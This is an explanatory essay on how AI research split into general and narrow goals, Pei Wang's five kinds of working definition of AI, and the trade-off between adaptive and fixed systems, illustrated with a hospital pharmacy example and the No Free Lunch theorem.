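# General and narrow AI as research goals: defining AI by capability, function or principle

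## How AI research divided into general and narrow goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence meant to work across many tasks and domains, including new ones. Narrow AI is a system or research programme aimed at one task or a fixed set of tasks. The people who founded AI in the 1950s had something like the whole range of human intelligence in mind and saw no need to call it "general". Most researchers later took up more limited problems, and in the early 2000s a small group who wanted to return to the original aim began to call it AGI. Large companies now use the term for what they are building, or say they have built.

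People who use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) have never agreed on its meaning. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, sorts projects by what they try to reproduce from human intelligence. Some researchers aim for a capability, the ability to solve certain problems. Some want mental functions, such as learning, reasoning and perceiving, and others look for a general principle that intelligent behaviour follows. Still others copy the structure of the brain or the outward behaviour of people. Wang thinks the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others, so a team that says only that it is building AGI has left its goal largely unspecified.

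### What the founders meant by AI

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a request for a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The study was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve the kinds of problems that only people could then solve. Their seven topics ranged from networks of artificial neurons to the role of randomness in creative thought. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they saw the main obstacle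 as programmers' inability to make full use of the machines they already had.

In their proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the four proposers expected a significant advance on one or more of the problems they listed if a well-chosen group worked on them for a summer. This was optimistic, but more careful than later accounts, which sometimes say that the founders expected a thinking machine within months. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, say this of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence".

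Twenty years later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, stated the aim more precisely in their lecture for the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) described what they called a physical symbol system, a machine that holds symbols, joins them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. General-purpose computers come very close to this description. They hypothesised that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action", by which they meant intelligence of the same scope as in human action. In any real situation the system can behave in ways that suit its own ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

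So Newell and Simon did not use "general" to mean unlimited. They also saw that a small task obscures the question of intelligence, because a programmer can foresee every variation in it and the program no longer has to cope with anything on its own. They said there was no single "intelligence principle", just as no "vital principle" accounts for life. Wang and some others in the AGI movement later disagreed with them on that point.

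### Two general projects and where they stopped

Newell and Simon had already built a program with "general" in its name. Their General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, broke a goal into subgoals and kept breaking those down until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk has to end up on the far peg, but it cannot move while smaller disks sit on top of it. Clearing those onto the spare peg becomes the next goal, and the same reasoning applies to the smaller stack. The program could also solve puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit (the answer is 526485 + 197485 = 723970).

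Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book on AGI, object that the problems the General Problem Solver handled were not really general, because the program did no learning. They allow that a mind probably needs this kind of goal-splitting to plan, but they think the program's rigid version restricted what it could handle. The general part was its search procedure. People had to describe each new problem to it, including the objects and the permitted moves, and it did not improve with practice. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes his own idea of a general-purpose system from this one. Newell and Simon wanted to treat all problems in a uniform manner, whereas Wang wants a system that starts with no assumptions about its domain and learns from whatever experience it gets.

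In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build highly parallel computers that would work by logical inference, draw on large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Engineers built parallel inference machines but achieved little of the project's larger ambition. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe both the project and the General Problem Solver as attempts at human-level intelligence that missed their original goals. They add that most AI researchers saw no dramatic progress toward those goals in either case.

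The reason for the Japanese project's failure is more open to argument. Pennachin and Goertzel blame a pure engineering approach with no underlying theory of mind. They think the research community wrongly concluded that combining all the pieces of intelligence in one system is a bad idea, when it should have learned to start from a sound concept of what the system is. The failure alone is consistent with either lesson, and Pennachin and Goertzel had their own general system, Novamente, to build.

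### The turn to narrow problems

Mainstream AI was already moving away from general systems when the Japanese project began. Wang dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s and says it happened partly because researchers recognised how difficult the original problem was. Researchers began to take a single domain, such as medical diagnosis, and try to build a good program for it. Pennachin and Goertzel define narrow AI as the creation of programs that show intelligence in a specialised area, and they grant that some are extremely successful.

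The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It ran on chips designed for chess, examined more than a hundred million positions a second, and scored them by features of chess positions that its engineers had chosen and tuned. None of this was useful outside chess. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) write that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to another domain without substantial reprogramming by people. They make the same criticism of Watson, IBM's later quiz-show program, and compare the reprogramming to performing brain surgery on a person each time she meets a new kind of task.

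Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, describe the turn as a gain in rigour. In the passage that Wang and Goertzel quote from the 2010 edition, they observe that researchers now more often build on existing theories than propose new ones, support their claims with theorems or hard experimental evidence, and show relevance to real applications where their predecessors had shown toy examples. (The Towers of Hanoi would be one of the toys.)

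In a 1997 interview with David Stork, Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, complained that AI had produced collections of specialists in small domains and left general intelligence almost untouched. Wang and Goertzel agreed, though they did not dismiss the practical results. They wrote in 2012 that theorems and experiments about narrow domains had kept accumulating without clear progress toward the field's original goal. Voss and Jovanović add that the intelligence now came from the programmer, who solved the problem, while the program merely implemented the solution.

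Both readings can be true, because Russell and Norvig are describing how researchers came to support their claims, while Minsky was talking about which claims they chose to pursue. Not everyone had abandoned the old aim, either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI during its first sixty years. He attributes their lack of success to the difficulty of the goal, not to a lack of effort or brilliance. Some of those who worked on narrow problems hoped that their results would eventually combine into general intelligence, and the AGI movement formed among people who doubted that this would happen.

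### How the AGI movement formed

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers and start a new arms race. Such AI mattered to him because it could replace human brains in running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He wrote the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, and the people who later popularised the term had not heard of his paper.

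The term "artificial general intelligence" came from a search for a book title. Ben Goertzel had taken his doctorate in mathematics partly because academic AI had so little to do with what he privately called "real AI". In 2001, he and Cassio Pennachin began work on a collection by researchers who shared his ambition. Its working title was *Real AI*, but Goertzel thought this too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Around 2002 he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Voss and Jovanović instead credit Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss together. Both accounts agree on the year and the book, which Springer published a few years later.

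Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives two reasons for avoiding the older name "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly insulting name for Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind actually has one. Another advantage of the new name was that it recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel was never wholly happy with the word "general", though, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

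Building a research community around the name took longer. Goertzel says he wanted money and collaborators for his own projects, as well as more work on general AI by others. He asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, to help him raise funds. Klein had little success with investors and decided that they should first make general AI research better known. In 2006 they used their own limited savings to hold a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which about 40 researchers attended. Goertzel says he only then fully realised how many AI researchers had ambitions, and even projects, in general AI that they hid from colleagues to protect their reputations.

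Between about 2004 and 2007, some established figures in mainstream AI were also calling for general-purpose systems. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, argued in 2005 for machines that people could teach to do any of thousands of human jobs. But the mainstream as a whole did not take up the idea, and the workshop's participants set up their own institutions. The first full AGI conference met at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009. Goertzel describes the journal as Wang's "baby", as the conferences were Goertzel's own. There is also an AGI Society.

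Goertzel kept the conferences open to every approach because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a favourite method, and he wanted to separate the two. This openness probably helped the movement grow, and it also let people join without settling what they were trying to build. Wang reports that participants in the first book and workshop agreed on neither a definition of AGI nor a route to it. In 2012 he and Goertzel still found no consensus on the exact objective. They wrote that the field was held together by the attitude that researchers should treat AI as one problem and could now attack it directly.

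### How companies took up the term

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, made rapid progress from 2012 onward and brought the term "AGI" to a far bigger audience. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go, several large companies began to describe their results as steps toward AGI. The term had spread partly through Legg, who was one of DeepMind's founders, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* mentions. OpenAI wrote its own definition into its charter. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and Wang now complains that many people think "AGI" and "large language model" mean the same thing and have never heard of the other meanings.

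Large language models also blur the old line between narrow and general. Engineers first train such a model on one task, predicting text, which sounds as narrow as chess, yet people can ask the finished system about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that even the first such models were general, though barely articulate, because predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world. If he is right, the mainstream reached generality by training on a narrow task. Pennachin and Goertzel had already allowed in their opening chapter that AGI might come from methods "totally unrelated" to any in their book.

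Companies' use of the term AGI has also drawn criticism from outside the movement. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society replied from within the movement on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which opens by objecting that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

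## What a definition of AI has to do for a project

Suppose a hospital's managers have heard that AGI has arrived and want it to manage the pharmacy's stock. The chief pharmacist currently decides which medicines to order, how much and when, throws out expired stock, and finds substitutes when a manufacturer stops delivering. Before the managers sign a contract, they have to write down what would count as success, and they can't work that out from the label "AGI".

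Researchers should first decide what they want a definition for. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) separates two kinds. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a word, which anyone can check with a survey. A working definition sets what the members of a project will mean by it. Wang thinks the dictionary definition of AI is fairly clear, as whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that definition to decide whether a paper is within the journal's scope. But he thinks it would lead to chaos as a research goal, because AI researchers have been doing so many different things.

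The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport makes much the same distinction in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020). He calls a definition forward-looking if it suggests what researchers ought to work on, and backward-looking if it rests on what they have tried or achieved. His example of a forward-looking definition is the conjecture behind the Dartmouth study.

Different definitions can also benefit different people. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) compares definitions by Marvin Minsky and Margaret Boden. In Minsky's, from 1968, AI makes machines do things that would require intelligence in people. In Boden's, from 1977, AI uses programs to help us understand intelligence, especially human thought. The hospital wants AI in Minsky's sense, while a psychologist who studies how pharmacists make decisions wants it in Boden's and would find a program that reproduced the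 pharmacists' mistakes useful.

According to Wang, researchers who refuse to define AI still reveal a definition through their choice of goals, methods and tests. If parts of a project rest on incompatible definitions, he expects problems that no technical fix can solve. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, agrees that a working definition can focus research, but would not call research misguided for lacking one. That seems fair for open-ended research. The hospital, however, will have to accept or reject a finished system, so it needs to say beforehand what it wants.

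### Carnap's four requirements

Wang takes his standards for a working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 was trying to settle what "probability" means. Carnap called this kind of task explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is more useful to science. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Alan Turing's definition of computability as a model case. Turing supplied a mathematical concept that fits people's informal idea of a procedure that one can carry out mechanically. The same work finds no equally compelling replacement for the idea of a *feasible* procedure, and intelligence is probably closer to feasibility than to computability in this respect.

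Carnap held that an explication is never strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory than another. The proceedings of the 2006 AGI workshop took the slightly different position that it was too early to conclude which conception of intelligence was the correct one. Xu (2024) quotes this and asks whether the field should not make the meaning clearer 18 years later. If Carnap was right, waiting will not reveal a correct conception, but researchers can still compare the ones they have, as Carnap did using four requirements.

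*Similarity* means that the new concept should fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Wang adds that a definition has to cover an ordinary human being without ruling out animal or machine intelligence. It should also exclude a program that merely sorts a list.

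A definition of AI should be exact. Chen's example of an inexact definition is the Cambridge Dictionary's entry for intelligence, which defines it as the ability to "understand and learn well". Understanding needs a definition as much as intelligence does, and "well" leaves the standard open. Chen also warns against words that mean different things when applied to people and to machines. An engineer can add memory to a computer, for instance, but not to a person.

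Carnap wanted concepts to be *fruitful*, meaning that they help scientists state general laws. Wang, who has a system to build, wants a definition that shows which features of human intelligence the builders must reproduce and which they can ignore. Stone's preferred definition does not do this. It describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by the ways people sense, learn, reason and act, though usually working quite differently. Almost any design would fit that description, so an engineer could not start work from it. Its breadth is an advantage for Stone's purpose, which is to mark out the whole field.

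*Simplicity.* Rapaport defines AI as computational cognition, the study of how far computation can account for cognition. He explains "cognition" with an open-ended list of more than a dozen items, from belief and consciousness to planning and sensation. Wang prefers a few essential features from which the others follow, because a simpler concept is easier to use. Rapaport expects each item to become precise as AI research succeeds. Carnap ranked simplicity last of his four requirements and wanted only as much of it as the other three permit.

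The requirements can conflict. In Carnap's example, "fish" once covered roughly everything that lived in the sea, including whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves whales out. They gave up some similarity to the old concept to get a more fruitful one. Wang's definition of intelligence, adapting to one's environment while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", is simple enough to fit in a sentence, but Stone objects that nobody can apply it without reading the two and a half pages of explanation that follow.

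The hospital would have the same difficulty. "No medicine runs out more than twice a year" is exact and simple, but a system could meet it by filling the cellar with stock, which few people would call intelligent. "The system understands the hospital's needs" is closer to what the managers have in mind, but they could never enforce it. Wang accepts that the final choice is a compromise and that researchers will weigh the requirements differently. Carnap's list can therefore rule out bad definitions, but it won't lead a hospital and a psychology laboratory to the same good one.

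### Five ways to resemble a person

Every working definition of AI, in Wang's view, describes the human mind from some angle and calls for a computer that is similar in that respect. He makes this precise with a small piece of notation. Over a period of time a person H has a sequence of percepts P (what comes in), a sequence of internal states S, and a sequence of actions A (what goes out). So does a computer C:

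H = ⟨P(H), S(H), A(H)⟩ and C = ⟨P(C), S(C), A(C)⟩

For the chief pharmacist, P includes stock counts, delivery notes and phone calls from the wards, S includes what she remembers and expects, and A includes her orders. A definition of AI specifies in what sense C is similar to H (C ≈ H), and each of Wang's five kinds of goal specifies a different sense.

| Respect | What the computer shares with a person | What the hospital would ask for |
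|---|---|---|
| Structure | Input, output and the brain's changes of state | A simulation of the pharmacist's brain |
| Behaviour | Input and output | Orders that nobody could tell from hers |
| Capability | Solutions to certain problems | Few shortages and little waste |
| Function | Ways of getting from a problem to a solution | Working forecasting, memory and planning |
| Principle | One rule that relates its whole experience to its whole behaviour | Sensible adjustment to whatever happens, including events nobody planned for |

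The descriptions of human intelligence become more general from the top of the table to the bottom.

Russell and Norvig's textbook has a better-known scheme, which sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or acting and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. The four resulting aims for AI are thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally, and Russell and Norvig choose the last. Acting humanly corresponds to Wang's definition by behaviour, and acting rationally is close to his definition by principle. Thinking humanly has no exact counterpart in Wang's scheme, which puts faithful brain models under structure and most psychological models under a milder version of behaviour.

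The hospital should ask early whether it wants a copy of its pharmacist or something better, and the four-way scheme brings out that question. The scheme is less helpful for choosing between narrow and general systems, because a fixed stock-control program and a system that learns from everything it encounters could both count as acting rationally. It also has no separate category for capability or function, although Wang observes that most AI textbooks, including Russell and Norvig's, devote their chapters to individual functions such as reasoning, learning and planning.

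### Brain simulation and the Turing test

Structure is the most demanding of the five. In Wang's notation it requires

P(C) ≈ P(H), S(C) ≈ S(H), A(C) ≈ A(H)

so that a computer with input like a person's goes through the same changes of state as the brain and produces similar output. Wang includes projects that set out to model the brain, but not ordinary artificial neural networks, whose designers took only inspiration from it. He has no quarrel with the difficulty of brain simulation or with its value to neuroscience. His objection is that it ties intelligence to human biology. Flying and flying like a bird are both reasonable engineering goals, but anyone who thinks they are the same goal will reject a great many good aircraft.

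The formula for behaviour leaves out the internal states:

P(C) ≈ P(H), A(C) ≈ A(H)

Its best-known form is the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test with five-minute conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges mistook it for the human 73% of the time.

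Turing did not treat his test as the definition of AI, though the public often does. He thought that a machine able to play the game well would be good enough, but he conceded that a machine that thought very differently from a person might fail. Wang makes the same point about extraterrestrials, who could be highly intelligent and still be easy to tell from humans, because human conversation depends on human bodies, history and culture as well as on intelligence. Turing also foresaw that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid detection, which would make it less useful to a hospital, for example.

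Most AGI projects therefore look to capability, function or principle, which leave more room for an intelligence unlike ours. One exception is Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a detailed model of cells in the neocortex, which Wang lists as an example of structure. He puts ChatGPT under behaviour, presumably because such models learn to continue text that people have written. That classification is debatable, since those who called GPT-4 a step towards AGI pointed to the breadth of its abilities, not its resemblance to a person.

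### Are the five goals incompatible?

Wang concludes that no single computer system could satisfy all five definitions to the same extent, and that the five are really separate research fields that share a name for historical reasons. Many researchers think the choice among them matters little in the long run. Some expect every approach to reach the same intelligence eventually. Others compare AI researchers to the blind men who each felt one part of an elephant, and expect someone to put the parts together. Wang rejects both views and prefers a poem by Su Shi, an eleventh-century Chinese writer, about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Both are views of the whole mountain, so nobody can assemble the mountain from them.

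This is too strong as a statement about what could exist. A human being trivially satisfies all five definitions. A computer that meets Wang's formula for structure also meets his formula for behaviour, which has the same conditions minus one. Wang anticipates this objection and argues that an accurate brain simulation need not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on the human body and human experience. He is right about any brain simulation that someone is likely to build, but a simulation without human experience does not have P(C) ≈ P(H), so it does not meet his formula for structure either.

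Wang's practical claim holds up better. Suppose the hospital tries three ordering systems. Engineers fitted the first to five years of orders and then froze it. The second starts out knowing little and revises its forecasts after every delivery. The third imitates the chief pharmacist, including her habit of ordering too much after a shortage. In the first year the frozen system has the fewest shortages, so it ranks highest on capability. Then the hospital opens a children's ward, and the frozen system keeps ordering for the hospital as it was before. On Wang's principle the second system was the most intelligent from the first day, even while it was performing worst, and the third ranks highest if the systems are judged by behaviour.

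A manager who asks which of the three systems is most intelligent has to choose a definition before anyone can answer. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that each type of AI needs its own standard of comparison, and that a project can pursue several aims but only one can be primary. He admits that nearly all the schools end up testing their systems on tasks. The manager could therefore give all three systems the same trial, but people would disagree about whether to judge them by the final score or by how the score changed with experience.

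Progress in getting large language models to predict human writing also brought a good deal of progress in capability. This one case can't refute Wang, who says only that progress toward one goal need not bring progress toward another. But it does suggest that the goals are closer in practice than his talk of separate fields implies.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the elephant view. It finds no family of AGI definitions satisfactory on its own and argues that a working definition would have to integrate them, which the field has not done. It does not supply such a definition, but argues that AGI, however defined, will require systems that adapt better. The hospital could combine requirements and demand both few shortages and the ability to cope with new wards. Its contract would still have to specify which requirement takes priority when a supplier can improve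 one only at the expense of the other. Stone's "big tent", in which many working definitions coexist, is good advice for a whole field, but a single project still has to make that decision.

### Rapaport's objection

Rapaport complains that Wang set out to define AI but defined only intelligence. He thinks "artificial" deserves attention too, because philosophers have argued about it at length. He reads John Searle's argument from biology as implying that being artificial rules out being intelligent. Wang also describes intelligence as fundamentally different from computation, and Rapaport asks what would then make an AI system artificial.

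Wang wrote in the paper that the underlying problem would hardly change if people said "computer intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he derives the definition of AI from the definition of intelligence. He distinguishes intelligence from computation by how a system solves problems. In his account, an intelligent system still runs on algorithms, but it combines small algorithmic steps afresh for each case instead of following a fixed algorithm for each type of problem.

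"Artificial" is harder to define than Wang allows. *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, proposes that an AI is anything both artificial and intelligent, then shows the problems with the usual substitutes for "artificial". "Machine" may include the human body. "Computer" may include people who do arithmetic, or exclude future systems that work in some other way. "Designed and built" seems to leave out systems that arise through artificial evolution. Anyone who wants to define the field has to deal with such cases, and Rapaport is right to press the point. The hospital doesn't have to, since any system it buys will be artificial on every one of these readings.

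## Choosing between a general and a narrow goal

The hospital's managers could ask for a program that only orders medicines, which is a narrow goal, or for a system that can take on whatever the pharmacy's work becomes, which is a general one. This choice is easy to confuse with the choice between a fixed system and an adaptive one. The hospital's frozen ordering system was fixed and the one that learned from every delivery was adaptive, but both were narrow. A large language model can help with hundreds of subjects even if its makers never update it. The AGI movement mostly wants systems that are both general and adaptive, and it doesn't separate its arguments for the two.

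### The case for adaptive systems

Wang's argument starts from events that a program's designer didn't foresee. Programs for a single domain often give each concept a strict definition, so that a pharmacy's order, for example, either is urgent or isn't. This works while the domain matches the designer's description, but the program may fail badly when something unexpected happens. AI researchers call such programs brittle. For a pharmacy, the unexpected event might be a new drug, a factory fire or an epidemic. No designer can list every such event in advance, and a program that covers only the listed cases will go wrong on others until somebody rewrites it.

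For this reason Wang puts learning ahead of present performance. Ordinary software does many things perfectly but learns almost nothing, which he thinks is why people don't see it as intelligent. He expects a general system to specialize with experience, much as people acquire expertise they weren't born with. After a year in the pharmacy it would be a pharmacy specialist, but unlike a purpose-built program, it could revise its expertise and apply some of it to similar work.

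The managers might prefer to buy several narrow programs, one for forecasting, one for expiry dates and one for substitutes, and add others as needed. Like most of the AGI movement, Wang and Goertzel doubt that such a bundle would add up to a general system. Wang's main reason is that separately built programs usually rest on different assumptions. For example, the forecasting program may assume that every order arrives in full, while the substitution program assumes that some don't. Engineers can easily pass data between such programs but have trouble getting consistent results. He also thinks solutions to particular problems mix general principles with tricks that work in only one domain, and that the two are very hard to separate afterwards.

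Wang compares the bundle to a box of tools. For any job, someone can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but no collection of tools can replace the hands. He would first build a general core that chose a tool for each problem, checked the result, and did the job adequately itself when no tool fitted.

The analogy shows that a bundle lacks something that can choose among the tools and manage without them, but it doesn't prove that engineers can't add this. A simple kind of chooser already works for prediction problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) studied a program that tries many learning methods, compares their predictions on data it has set aside, and keeps the best method. Even with many candidates, the program seldom picked one that merely happened to suit that data. But in such experiments people have already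 collected the data and decided what counts as a right answer, whereas Wang's core would often have to work out for itself what the problem was. These results therefore weaken his claim about bundling without refuting it.

### The case for narrow systems

Wang concedes that the most efficient solutions are almost always specific to one problem. He adds that anyone who can get an optimal solution should use it, though he wouldn't call the result AI. If the hospital uses forty boxes of saline a day and the supplier never fails, a simple formula will set the order with almost no effort, and a system that learns would add little.

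Narrow systems are also easier to test. Engineers normally specify a product's operating conditions and then check that it works in them. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have objected that nobody can do this for a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment, because it has no standard operating conditions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection in a wider case against AGI as a goal. Adaptation makes testing harder still, since a system that passed its tests in January will have changed by June. The hospital could test the adaptation itself by confronting the system with invented changes and counting its mistakes until it recovers. This is a reasonable way to test its response to changes that people can foresee, but the case for general systems depends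 largely on how they handle unforeseen ones.

For some narrow programs, engineers can get a stronger assurance than testing provides. In a report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. When a solver reasons by sound formal rules, its conclusions are guaranteed to follow from what it was given. Engineers use solvers to check computer chips and software, and organisations use them to plan work and allocate resources, a task similar to managing the pharmacy's budget. Large language models reason plausibly but come with no such guarantee. However, a solver's guarantee covers only the conditions that people wrote down, so it does not protect against an outdated description of the pharmacy.

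As for safety, a program that outputs only an order quantity can do limited damage, and the hospital can cap the quantity. A general system with access to email, suppliers' accounts and patients' records can go wrong in many more ways. Narrow systems can still be dangerous in the wrong hands. AAAI gives the example of a system meant to avoid toxic molecules, which people made generate highly toxic ones by flipping a single sign.

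Researchers' most common worries about AI also apply to narrow systems. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Among about 3,700 answers, malicious use was the most common, at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, while 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. A narrow goal helps more against unexpected behaviour by the system than against bad intentions in the people who use it.

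### How often the work has to change

How much adaptation is worth depends on how often things change, and the hospital can estimate this. Suppose it is comparing a fixed ordering routine with an adaptive system, and that their records look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Fixed routine | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders right in ordinary times | 98% | 90% |
| Orders right just after a change | 20%, for 50 orders | 50%, for 5 orders |
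| Extra mistakes caused by each change | 39 | 2 |

The pharmacy places the 50 orders while a programmer rewrites the fixed routine. The routine gets 40 of them wrong instead of the usual one, so the change causes 39 extra mistakes. The adaptive system gets an average of 2.5 of its five orders wrong instead of the usual 0.5, so the change causes two extra mistakes.

Let N be the number of orders from one change to the next, with N at least 50. The numbers of correct orders are then:

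Fixed: 0.98 × (N − 50) + 0.20 × 50 = 0.98N − 39

Adaptive: 0.90 × (N − 5) + 0.50 × 5 = 0.90N − 2

The two systems break even when 0.08N = 37, or at about one change every 463 orders. A pharmacy that places 100 orders a week should prefer the adaptive system if something important changes more often than about every four and a half weeks, and the fixed routine if changes are rarer. With a change every 200 orders, the fixed routine gets 157 right and the adaptive system 178. With a change every 2,000 orders, the fixed routine gets 1,921 right and the adaptive system 1,798.

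The break-even point depends heavily on these figures. If the programmer can rewrite the routine in the time it takes to process 10 orders, each change causes 7.8 extra mistakes instead of 39, and the break-even point moves to about one change every 73 orders. If the adaptive system's accuracy between changes rises from 90% to 96%, the system is worth having even when changes come only once every 1,800 orders. So a hospital with a good programmer on call has less need of an adaptive system, and a manufacturer of adaptive systems may gain more by improving their everyday accuracy than by speeding up their recovery after a change.

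This sum counts all mistakes as equally bad, but forty wrong orders in the weeks after a children's ward opens could do more harm than forty spread over a year. It also leaves out the programmer's wages and assumes that somebody notices each change immediately.

More importantly, both systems in the example only order medicines, so the calculation supports adaptation within one job but has little bearing on generality. To argue for a general system, the managers would have to estimate how often they will need a new kind of job done, such as drawing up a rota for the pharmacists. The fixed routine couldn't do that until someone wrote another program. If the hospital expects only one such job every ten years, it doesn't need AGI for its pharmacy.

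Boris Kriuk's monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes a goal between narrow AI and AGI, which is to remove the need for people to set hyperparameters. These are the settings that engineers choose for a learning system because it does not learn them from data, such as the size of a neural network and how strongly each error changes it. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such decisions. He calls a system adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks without people setting its hyperparameters.

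Kriuk arranges AI in four stages. Narrow systems need many settings. Automated systems tune those settings by methods that have settings of their own. Adaptive systems would need none, and general systems would also form their own goals. He grants that scaling up models has greatly widened the range of tasks they cover, but thinks it has done less to free them from human adjustment and almost nothing to let them change their own structure. For example, a huge neural network does not turn into a simple decision tree when one would suit the problem better.

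Zero is a clear target, and Kriuk says that no existing system meets it. But counting settings is an odd way to measure adaptation. An automatic process could choose every setting of an ordering program that never changes afterwards, and the program would go wrong when the children's ward opened. Kriuk also counts choosing a prompt, the instructions a user types to a language model, as a kind of hyperparameter selection. By that standard, a system falls short if someone has to tell it about the new ward, even though the chief pharmacist would need to be told too.

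### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some people think the No Free Lunch theorems of the 1990s settle the choice in favour of narrow systems. These theorems show that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems.

The smallest example has two medicines, a and b. Let f(a) be 1 if medicine a will run short this month and 0 if it won't, and likewise for f(b). There are four functions from {a, b} to {0, 1}, so there are four ways the month could go. A learner sees f(a) and has to guess f(b). It needs to decide only what to guess after a 0 and what to guess after a 1, which leaves four possible rules:

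| f(a) | f(b) | Guess the same as a | Guess the opposite of a | Always guess 0 | Always guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule is correct on two of the four functions, so no learner that uses f(a) does better than one that ignores it.

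Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the general form of the no-free-lunch result. If there are k possible labels and every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, any method mislabels an average of (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases. That is half of them with two labels and nine-tenths with ten, the same as random guessing.

The usual reply is that some possible problems are more likely than others. If all were equally likely, Lattimore and Hutter point out, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. In the medicine example, if one factory makes both medicines, they tend to run short together. If the first and last rows of the table therefore have a probability of 40% each and the middle rows 10% each, "Guess the same as a" is now right 80% of the time.

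But unequal probabilities alone are not enough. If the first two rows have 40% each and the last two 10% each, medicine a seldom runs short, but its supply still carries no information about b, and all four rules are at 50% again. The reply works only if the world has regularities that connect what a learner has seen with what it hasn't.

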